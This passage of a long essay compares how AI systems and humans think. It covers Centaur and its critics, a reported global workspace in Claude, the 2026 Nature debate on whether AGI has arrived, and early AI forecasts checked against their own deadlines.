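People weren't given the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to machines. The researchers show examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But plenty of economics students can define a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one in a table of payoffs.

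A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then had to say in a separate query which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04, and OpenAI's o3-mini, another such model, scored 0.03. So even in early 2025, language models were not all this inconsistent. R1 still failed at 52% of the edits in the first experiment, though.

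Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on 2026 systems. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a related gap in reasoning about what other people know. For example, a model may correctly say that a customer who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk doesn't know it has gone sour, and then predict that she will complain to the manager before opening it. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised 99.4% of the mental states but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that depended on them. The gap was much smaller on a second benchmark, and on part of a third, a Qwen model was better at applying mental states than at recognising them. Changing the prompt recovered part of the missing performance, so in some of these failures the model has the ability but doesn't use it.

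### Centaur and its critics

These experiments mostly tested for differences, but *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model designed to behave like people, mistakes included. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns which one pays better.

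The researchers held back the data from a tenth of the participants and checked how much probability Centaur gave to the choices those people made. The average was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments (all converted from the published scores). Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, when they added a third option, and when they tested it on logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

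Centaur's outputs also helped predict how long people took to respond. People generally respond more slowly when they are torn between options, and Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million human response times, against 77% for the specialised models. However, a separate statistical formula turned that uncertainty into a time. Centaur itself does the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, so this isn't a match in Pylyshyn's sense.

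Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Binz and colleagues had Centaur make all the choices itself in a few experiments, and in one with two slot machines it averaged 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found systematic differences from human behaviour when they used Centaur as a simulated participant.

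Other critics asked whether Centaur's answers depend on the task at all. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on four experiments by deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed, or telling the model always to output the letter J.

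Centaur's predictions got worse in every case, so it does use the instructions. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and when told to output J. With only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two of the four.

The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds, because the text still showed a participant pressing other keys, and anyone predicting that participant would expect them to keep doing so. A better test used only the sequence of keys. It shows that Centaur can predict some choices well just from habits such as repeating or alternating keys. These are real human habits, but a model that has learned them may not have learned how people think about slot machines.

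University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found large differences between the model, Centaur, and people in short-term memory and reaction time. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it would give a reaction time of 1 millisecond when prompted to. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock and the human mind to a clock with hands: both show the same time, but you can't learn about gears by studying the digital one.

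The reaction time is weak evidence, because the speed the model reports is only text it generated. The 256 digits are a serious problem for a model of the human mind. Limited memory is one of the main reasons people add in columns on paper, and a system without that limit doesn't need the same methods.

Centaur may be more useful as a tool for finding theories than as a theory. In one case study, Binz and colleagues looked at choices that Centaur predicted but a simple written strategy didn't, and used them to improve the strategy until it predicted as well as Centaur. A psychologist can read the improved strategy and test it on new people, perhaps while they think aloud. The critics mostly tested Centaur itself, whose base model dates from 2024, and no one seems to have built an equivalent from a 2026 system.

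### A workspace inside Claude

Minds can also be alike in how they are organised. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously, in many specialised processes at once. A small part of the information becomes available to all of these processes, and we can report that part, hold it in mind and reason with it. When the column adder thinks "carry 1", her workspace contains the 1 but not the muscle commands that move her pen.

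In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar has developed in Claude. They introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens identifies what the model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does.

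They call these representations the J-space. Claude can report what the J-space contains, and on request it can bring a particular thing to mind there and keep it there. Claude also uses the J-space for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write out, and many different later computations can use the contents. Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about function, and do not claim to have shown that Claude experiences anything. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article whose author reproduced a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

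The likeness is also incomplete. According to the theory, signals in the brain travel back and forth between distant areas and keep one another going. In a language model, information moves through the layers in only one direction while the model produces each word or part of a word. Whether this difference matters depends on whether the theory is about what a workspace does or how brains produce one.

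Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who developed the brain version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache explain that the report was still changing while they exchanged questions with Anthropic, partly because of those questions. That probably improved the report, but it means their commentary is not an independent check. Apart from the small example on an open model, no one seems to have published a replication on other companies' 2026 systems yet.

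### When a different process is a worse one

Evidence about process can show, to a reasonable standard, whether two systems use the same method. It can also help predict where a system will fail. If we know that Claude's rule for the row of colours depends on their code numbers, we can expect errors when someone changes the codes. In preliminary tests on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues found signs that models do depend on the usual numbering.

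Claude's rule is worse because it stops working when something irrelevant changes, not because a person wouldn't use it. Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit is a good way to add two-digit numbers, provided the estimate is close enough. Deep Blue's huge searches also worked well. Human methods have weaknesses too, such as forgetting to carry when adding in columns.

Whether a difference from humans counts as a fault depends on what the system is for. Recalling 256 digits is a defect in a model of human memory, but it would be useful in an assistant that has to copy an account number correctly.

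## Whether the difference is one of kind

Claude adds 36 and 59 in a way that no school teaches, but few people would deny it a mind for that reason alone. Critics who say that AI systems differ from us in kind usually mean something deeper. Some mean only that the systems work differently from brains. Others mean that the systems don't understand anything, that they have no aims or body of their own, or that they have no conscious experience.

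Any of these can be true without the others. Block's Martians could understand, want and feel as much as we do, with brains that work quite differently from ours. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) points out that scientists already look for cognition in bees, octopuses and even slime moulds, on the assumption that systems with very different structures can have it.

Understanding can be missing where nearly everything else is the same. Suppose two singers perform an Italian aria, but only one knows Italian and the other learned the words by sound. Both have human brains, bodies, ambitions and feelings. Their brains must differ somehow, but that difference is tiny compared with the difference between a brain and a chip.

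Neurologists have described patients with damage deep in the brain who show little agency and sit idle for hours, yet answer questions and solve problems normally when asked. Similarly, people with almost complete paralysis of the body can go on thinking and feeling as before.

Experience is the hardest to separate from the rest. David Chalmers imagined a "zombie" that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but feels nothing. Many philosophers doubt that such a being is possible. Feeling without much understanding is more familiar. A newborn, for example, can feel hunger while understanding almost nothing.

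### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They accept that language models work differently from people and argue that the models have general intelligence anyway. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the essay, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes parts of it. The argument goes roughly like this:

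1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything or can do every mental task.
2. So general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and strong performance within them, but not perfection, universal mastery, human-like workings or superhuman ability.
3. We decide that other people have it from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
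4. Current language models do at least as well as people whom we credit with general intelligence.
5. Therefore they have it too.

For the fourth premise, Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require, because hardly any person would qualify. They argue that the best models had already reached the first two tiers.

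They also answer a series of standard objections, some better than others.

One objection is that language models have no internal model of the world. One reply is that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example that a dropped glass will break on concrete but probably not on a pillow. That is a reasonable test of a world model, but the man in Searle's Chinese room could pass it too, so passing it doesn't show understanding in Searle's sense.

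Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and his co-authors call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, noticed a tension between this argument and the essay's starting definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that *humans* can do. Chen and his co-authors could fix that by leaving out tasks that require movement, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

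Hawking is a weaker example than he seems because he had the full use of his body until he was about 20. His case shows that someone can keep their intelligence after losing movement, not that anyone could acquire it without ever moving. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* focuses on how intelligence is acquired, arguing that infants' touch, movement and shared attention with others ground their later abstract reasoning. That may well be true of infants, but it leaves open whether a machine has to learn the same way.

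The essay answers the objection that models start nothing on their own by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when consulted. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in response to new situations. The brain-damaged patients seem to be evidence for the essay's view on this point, since they lack initiative but do well when asked.

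The four researchers respond to the point about false statements by saying that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. One commenter answered that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge ends. Knowing the limits of your knowledge is a separate ability from being right, and the essay's reply doesn't address it.

They also reject the complaint that models need far more data than children do, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in one year. Chollet would agree that the two play equally well, but not that they are equally intelligent, so this argument works only for someone who already defines intelligence by performance.

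### The reply

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AGI, published a short response in *Nature* and then a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the essay mistakes increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence for the real thing.

They say researchers introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems with robust and flexible competence, including in conditions the systems have not met before. They argue that benchmarks can't establish such competence, because a benchmark tests particular skills under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train models on its questions or on close imitations. They cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, a sign that the models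 weren't relying on it, and became unstable after small changes to the questions.

Their other main premise is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and then did the same with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Capraro writes that identical outputs can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines" (in a summary reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved*, 2026).

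Their best example is a 2025 study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, which concealed a difference in how they handled uncertainty. People tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the input explicitly warned of uncertainty.

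The appeal to the original definition is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite Legg and Hutter for it, but Legg and Hutter's measure counts only results. It supports the demand for wide and flexible success, but not the argument about process.

### The premise on which they part

Both sides agree that people have general intelligence, that language models score very well on tests, and that the models work differently from people. They disagree about the third premise of Chen's argument, that behaviour is as good evidence about a machine as it is about a person.

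If a stranger multiplies two four-digit numbers in her head, you can safely assume that she can also count her change and read a bus timetable. That inference depends on what we know about people, so you can't make it about a calculator that does the same multiplication.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the discussion at Daily Nous. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that lots of people had been making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and checking more carefully would not be biased. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

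Chen and his co-authors have an answer to the calculator objection. A calculator is good at one thing, whereas researchers have tested language models on a great many, so there is less left to infer. But nobody can test everything, and general intelligence also has to cover what nobody has tested. The dispute is therefore partly about an empirical question, whether models break down in new conditions more often than people with the same test scores.

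In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the essay's conclusion to functionalism, which isn't quite the right word for a view based on how a machine behaves. Functionalists usually define a mental state by what it does inside a system, including its effects on other mental states. They can therefore deny that Block's lookup machine thinks, which someone who counts only behaviour can't do.

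The question may also have no yes-or-no answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that any single scale for measuring it would be arbitrary. On this view, AI is likely to combine superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same domain. Both sides of the *Nature* exchange could then be describing the same system accurately.

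### Which of the reply's claims have aged

The claim that flexibility "remains elusive" has held up least well. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in very few moves, although those games are much tidier than most real situations. But Astra is still unreliable in a way that would be very unusual in a person. ARC Prize found that, with the standard harness, its score fell from 35.2% to 17.5% when its reasoning effort was raised from "none" to "low".

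Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also wrote that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. The studies they cite date from 2023 and mostly estimated which tasks AI could affect, without trying it out on the job. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more recent results that OpenAI reports for Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computers, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are more than a small fraction, but an employee who failed at over a quarter of her computer tasks, as Astra did on OSWorld, wouldn't be considered reliable. The scores are also the company's own figures, and they come from tests rather than jobs.

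Their economic claims are harder to refute with a new test score. One is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which aren't over yet. Another is that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns from AI. Chen and his co-authors would say that profit is a possible result of intelligence, not part of it. They have a point, since a bright new graduate may earn her employer nothing in her first year.

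The finding about overconfident judgments of news sources still stands for the models tested, but no one seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026.

### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be like us

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that no one can build a human-like mind by training a system on data, at least in the next few decades, and they offer a mathematical proof. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they still see value in AI as psychology, which uses programs to state and test theories about how people think, as Newell and Simon did. They distinguish this from AI as engineering, the attempt to build a human-level or human-like system by machine learning.

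The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw any number of error-free examples of situations and what people do in them, and can use any machine-learning method, present or future, at no cost. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

where s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that people might show in that situation, and ε is a small margin. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show three of them, picking at random succeeds 30% of the time, so 31% could be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to find such a program every time.

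The theorem is that no method can do this in a reasonable time as the situations become more complex. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. This problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method and most experts believe there isn't one.

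Suppose Ingenia did have a fast learning method. You could give it the labelled strings and test whether the resulting program did better than chance. If it did, a perfect program must exist, and if it kept failing, you could conclude that there was none. A fast learner would therefore solve the NP-hard problem quickly. If the number of steps instead doubled with each extra bit, a situation that takes 300 bits to describe, or about 40 characters of text, would take some 10⁹⁰ steps.

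Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour in the story, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method that learned human behaviour might fail completely on that function's output, and then nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew.

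Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof applies equally well, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. A defender could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, while the theorem is about what happens as problems grow. That objection doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, which is sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This task is easy at any size, yet the same reasoning would imply that learning it is intractable.

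Human behaviour might contain equally unpredictable parts, since people can follow almost any procedure. Guerzhoy doubts they can do this in their heads, because working memory is so limited. They use pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn.

The objection seems right to both methodological critics and defenders of machine learning only if they recognise that Guerzhoy hasn't shown that a machine *can* learn human behaviour from data. That depends on whether the system starts with the right inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. Children evidently have a suitable bias for learning to behave like people, though evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

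The distinction between engineering and psychology holds even if the proof fails, because a system that copied people perfectly might be as hard to understand as they are. In 2026 van Rooij told Radboud University that cognitive scientists can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

### Beliefs and understanding

A system that doesn't work like a person might still believe things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein write that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires as some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have representations of the world, partly because researchers can find these inside the models. They are less sure that the models have stable enough dispositions to act.

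*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might be useful even to a system trained only to predict text. Someone planning a journey from Prague to Toronto does better with accurate beliefs about the world, and so might a system that has to predict a text about the journey.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined wanting and believing without reference to brains. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Suppose an AI assistant has to get its user to a ten o'clock meeting and books the 7:10 train because the 8:10 arrives too late. If it behaves like this fairly consistently, it meets the definitions of both wanting and believing.

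*AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls accounts like this narrow. Wide accounts also require a believer to be disposed to have conscious experiences, such as a jolt of alarm on finding that the 7:10 isn't running. On a wide account, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on whether it can have experiences. Even so, the paper finds that language agents, which are language models connected to memory and tools, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers.

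Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest with their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. They start from everyday descriptions of what ChatGPT does, such as answering a question or suggesting a restaurant, and take them literally. They then argue from the links between mental concepts that answering a question normally requires understanding it and knowing something, that knowing something requires believing it, and that suggesting something requires intending to.

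The first step is the easiest to resist. A parking machine "asks" for your registration number, but nobody thinks the machine is curious. Cappelen and Dever can reply that many such descriptions of ChatGPT fit together across many subjects, while the parking machine's question isn't part of any such pattern. This is a good reply when the descriptions do fit together, but it is weaker for a model that defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then breaks it.

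### Conscious experience

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to assess whether an AI system is conscious without relying on what it says about itself. A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence because it learned to talk from people who describe their feelings. The group used several scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 indicators, such as a global workspace, feedback loops in perception, and monitoring of which perceptions are reliable. Assessors examine how a system is built and how it works to see which indicators it has. The group found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems that existed in 2023, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. A later version, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, uses the indicators to raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious, not to give a verdict.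 The workspace that Anthropic reports in Claude would raise that probability somewhat for anyone who accepts the theory behind that indicator. But the method mostly relies on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If Searle is right that it isn't, a system could have all 14 indicators and not be conscious.

### "AGI has arrived"

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the model's release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both run companies that benefit if customers believe them.

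Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester. Forrester also criticises Marcus, who had helped develop Hendrycks's definition of AGI, for pointing instead to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

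If Huang and Brockman meant that Astra can do most mental work as well as people, they could be right even if it differs from us in all four ways. The AGI Society tried to check this claim about ability by measuring Astra against tests that researchers had already published. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that the evidence has large gaps. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

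Other tests on the list require much more than an exam does. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Employment Test, a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. OpenAI's published results for Astra cover areas such as reasoning, software engineering, science and computer use, but nothing like the Coffee Test. Chen and his co-authors would excuse Astra from that test because it requires a body, but they would have less reason to excuse it from the desk jobs in the Employment Test.

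Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the solution is correct, it might reach even the highest of Chen's three tiers. But a more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly declines to count one system's discovery as evidence that another is generally intelligent.

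## Forecasts of 1950 to 1979 judged against their own deadlines

Some forecasts from the field's first thirty years gave a date and a task that others could check, unlike Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, which did not say what would count as AGI. In a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original text of many of these forecasts. He concluded that early AI hype was real, but that later writers often exaggerate the best-known examples.

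The table includes forecasts by Turing, Simon and several people not yet introduced. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who worked on wartime codes with Turing. Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, and Douglas Hofstadter wrote the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Dartmouth organisers ran the 1956 summer workshop that gave the field its name.

| Forecast | Deadline | When it came true | What people dispute |
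|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine fools an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 2025, or 2014 on weak evidence | Whether a machine may play a character |
| Turing, 1950: people can speak of machines thinking without contradiction | 2000 | Not yet | Whose opinion counts |
| Dartmouth, 1955: a "significant advance" on at least one problem | Summer 1956 | Perhaps on time | What a significant advance is |
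| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | November 1967 | 1997 | The title wasn't at stake |
| Simon, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | November 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | Whether proving someone else's conjecture is enough |
| Simon, 1957: critics value a computer's music | November 1967 | Probably by 1997 | Which critics, and how many |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or about programs | November 1967 | Probably never | What counts as being about a program |
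| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet | How much the context softens it |
| Good, 1959 to 1970: an artificial brain, later an "ultraintelligent machine" | From 1978 to 2004 | Not yet | Whether all his forecasts concern the same machine |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1987 to 1997 | Not by then | How long a generation is, and whether 2026 systems qualify |
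| *Life* magazine, 1970: average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1978 | Not by then | Minsky denied saying it |
| Hofstadter, 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | None | Proved wrong in 1997 | Little |

### Turing's fifty years

Turing wrote that "in about fifty years' time" computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Later writers tend to overstate this forecast. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) first gives it correctly as a 30% pass rate, but two pages later gives it as a claim that an AI would pass the test by 2000. Turing told BBC listeners in 1952 that a machine that could win with no questions barred would take at least 100 years.

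He had also estimated the work involved. He expected the program to need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he himself could write about 1,000 digits of program a day. In fifty years, sixty people working at that rate would write

> 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

digits, as long as they never had to throw anything away. Turing wanted a faster method and suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

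The hardware was ready by 2000, when many home computers had about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of memory, but the software wasn't. A.L.I.C.E., which won that year's Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, still matched patterns much as ELIZA had in the 1960s. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and odd English. GPT-4.5's 73% in Jones and Bergen's study is much stronger evidence, and by that result Turing's date was about 25 years too early.

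Turing correctly expected that teaching a machine would work better than writing every line of its program, but he underestimated the storage it would need. Stored at 16 bits per number, LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 6,500 times the space he allowed.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". In 2000, anyone who spoke that way could still expect to be contradicted. In September 2026, Marcus contradicted Huang within a few hours.

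### A summer at Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College studying artificial intelligence. Their starting conjecture, which had no deadline, was that every feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They forecast that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" over the summer on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

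Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because in 2014 machines still hadn't mastered any of these tasks. But the organisers hadn't promised to finish any of them. The most advanced program at the workshop was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Newell and Simon had designed it before they arrived, so it is hard to count it as a result of the workshop. The proposal didn't define what would count as a significant advance, so the forecast could hardly fail. McCarthy was still disappointed, and said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than expected.

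The optimism was understandable at the time. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the organisers were among the people who knew most about computers, and that they had often solved hard problems by making a simple model and improving it. Machines were already doing calculations that only highly trained people could do, so there was no obvious reason why understanding an English sentence should be harder. But IBM's 701 computer had only 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about four typed pages, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's capacity was wasted.

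### Simon's four predictions

Simon gave his four ten-year predictions in an after-dinner speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so they had to come true by November 1967. Simon and Newell published the speech as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

Simon warned his audience that successful programs were "still very few". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his examples, including a program that could learn to tell an O from an A, a computer that designed small electric motors and another that played a fair game of checkers.

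Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read the articles on Newell and Simon's own chess program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

He was right to laugh, because the best program of 1967, MIT's Mac Hack, had a tournament rating of about 1,500. The world champion, Tigran Petrosian, was rated more than 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect about one point from 300 games.

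Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, almost 30 years after Simon's 1967 deadline. The match wasn't for the world title, so Deep Blue didn't become champion. Simon had made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing, and since the official championship is open only to people, his forecast is technically excused. The excuse is weak, though, because no program was good enough to win the title in 1967.

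Simon said a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The Logic Theorist had proved only theorems that mathematicians already knew. By 2002, according to Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, computers had done the discovering and the proving separately. A general theorem-proving program had settled the Robbins problem, a well-known algebra question posed by a person, and the program Graffiti had come up with conjectures that interested mathematicians but hadn't proved them.

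The Robbins proof dates from 1996, so someone who thinks proving an important conjecture is enough could call the prediction 29 years late. Colton wanted the machine to find the theorem as well. He thought Simon and Newell had failed mainly because they implicitly assumed the computer would work on its own.

The results of 2026 are a much better fit. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by the company's model that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. Whether they can had been an open question for about 90 years. People had posed the problem, but the proof also had to establish which of two possible answers was right. Sceptics' forecasts can fail too. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium Prize problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*.

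Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result is controversial. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge say the result took ideas from their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. If they are right, part of the discovery was human. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution.

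In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. That is close to the independence Colton had in mind, although OpenAI supplied about 4,000 problems to work on.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the 17 million lines of Lean code through several checkers and found no errors. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified the proof. However, Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement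 at the top of the file, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team has yet reported checking that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

This proof fits Simon's wording less well than the Navier–Stokes proof, because Riemann supplied the theorem and Alpöge chose the approach, though Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand. On Colton's stricter reading, September 2026 is probably the fairest date, almost 59 years after the deadline.

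**Music.** The forecast was that critics would accept a computer's music "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". In 1957 Simon already had one "competent judge" who found the compositions of the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer aesthetically interesting. That is weaker praise than Simon forecast, and ten years later critics in general had not gone further.

By the 1990s, David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence was writing pieces in the style of dead composers. At a concert in Oregon in 1997, the audience heard a piece by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by a music professor, and mostly took the program's piece for the real Bach. The judges were a concert audience rather than a panel of critics, and Cope chose which pieces people heard. Still, 1997 is a reasonable date for when Simon's forecast came true, unless he meant that critics had to agree.

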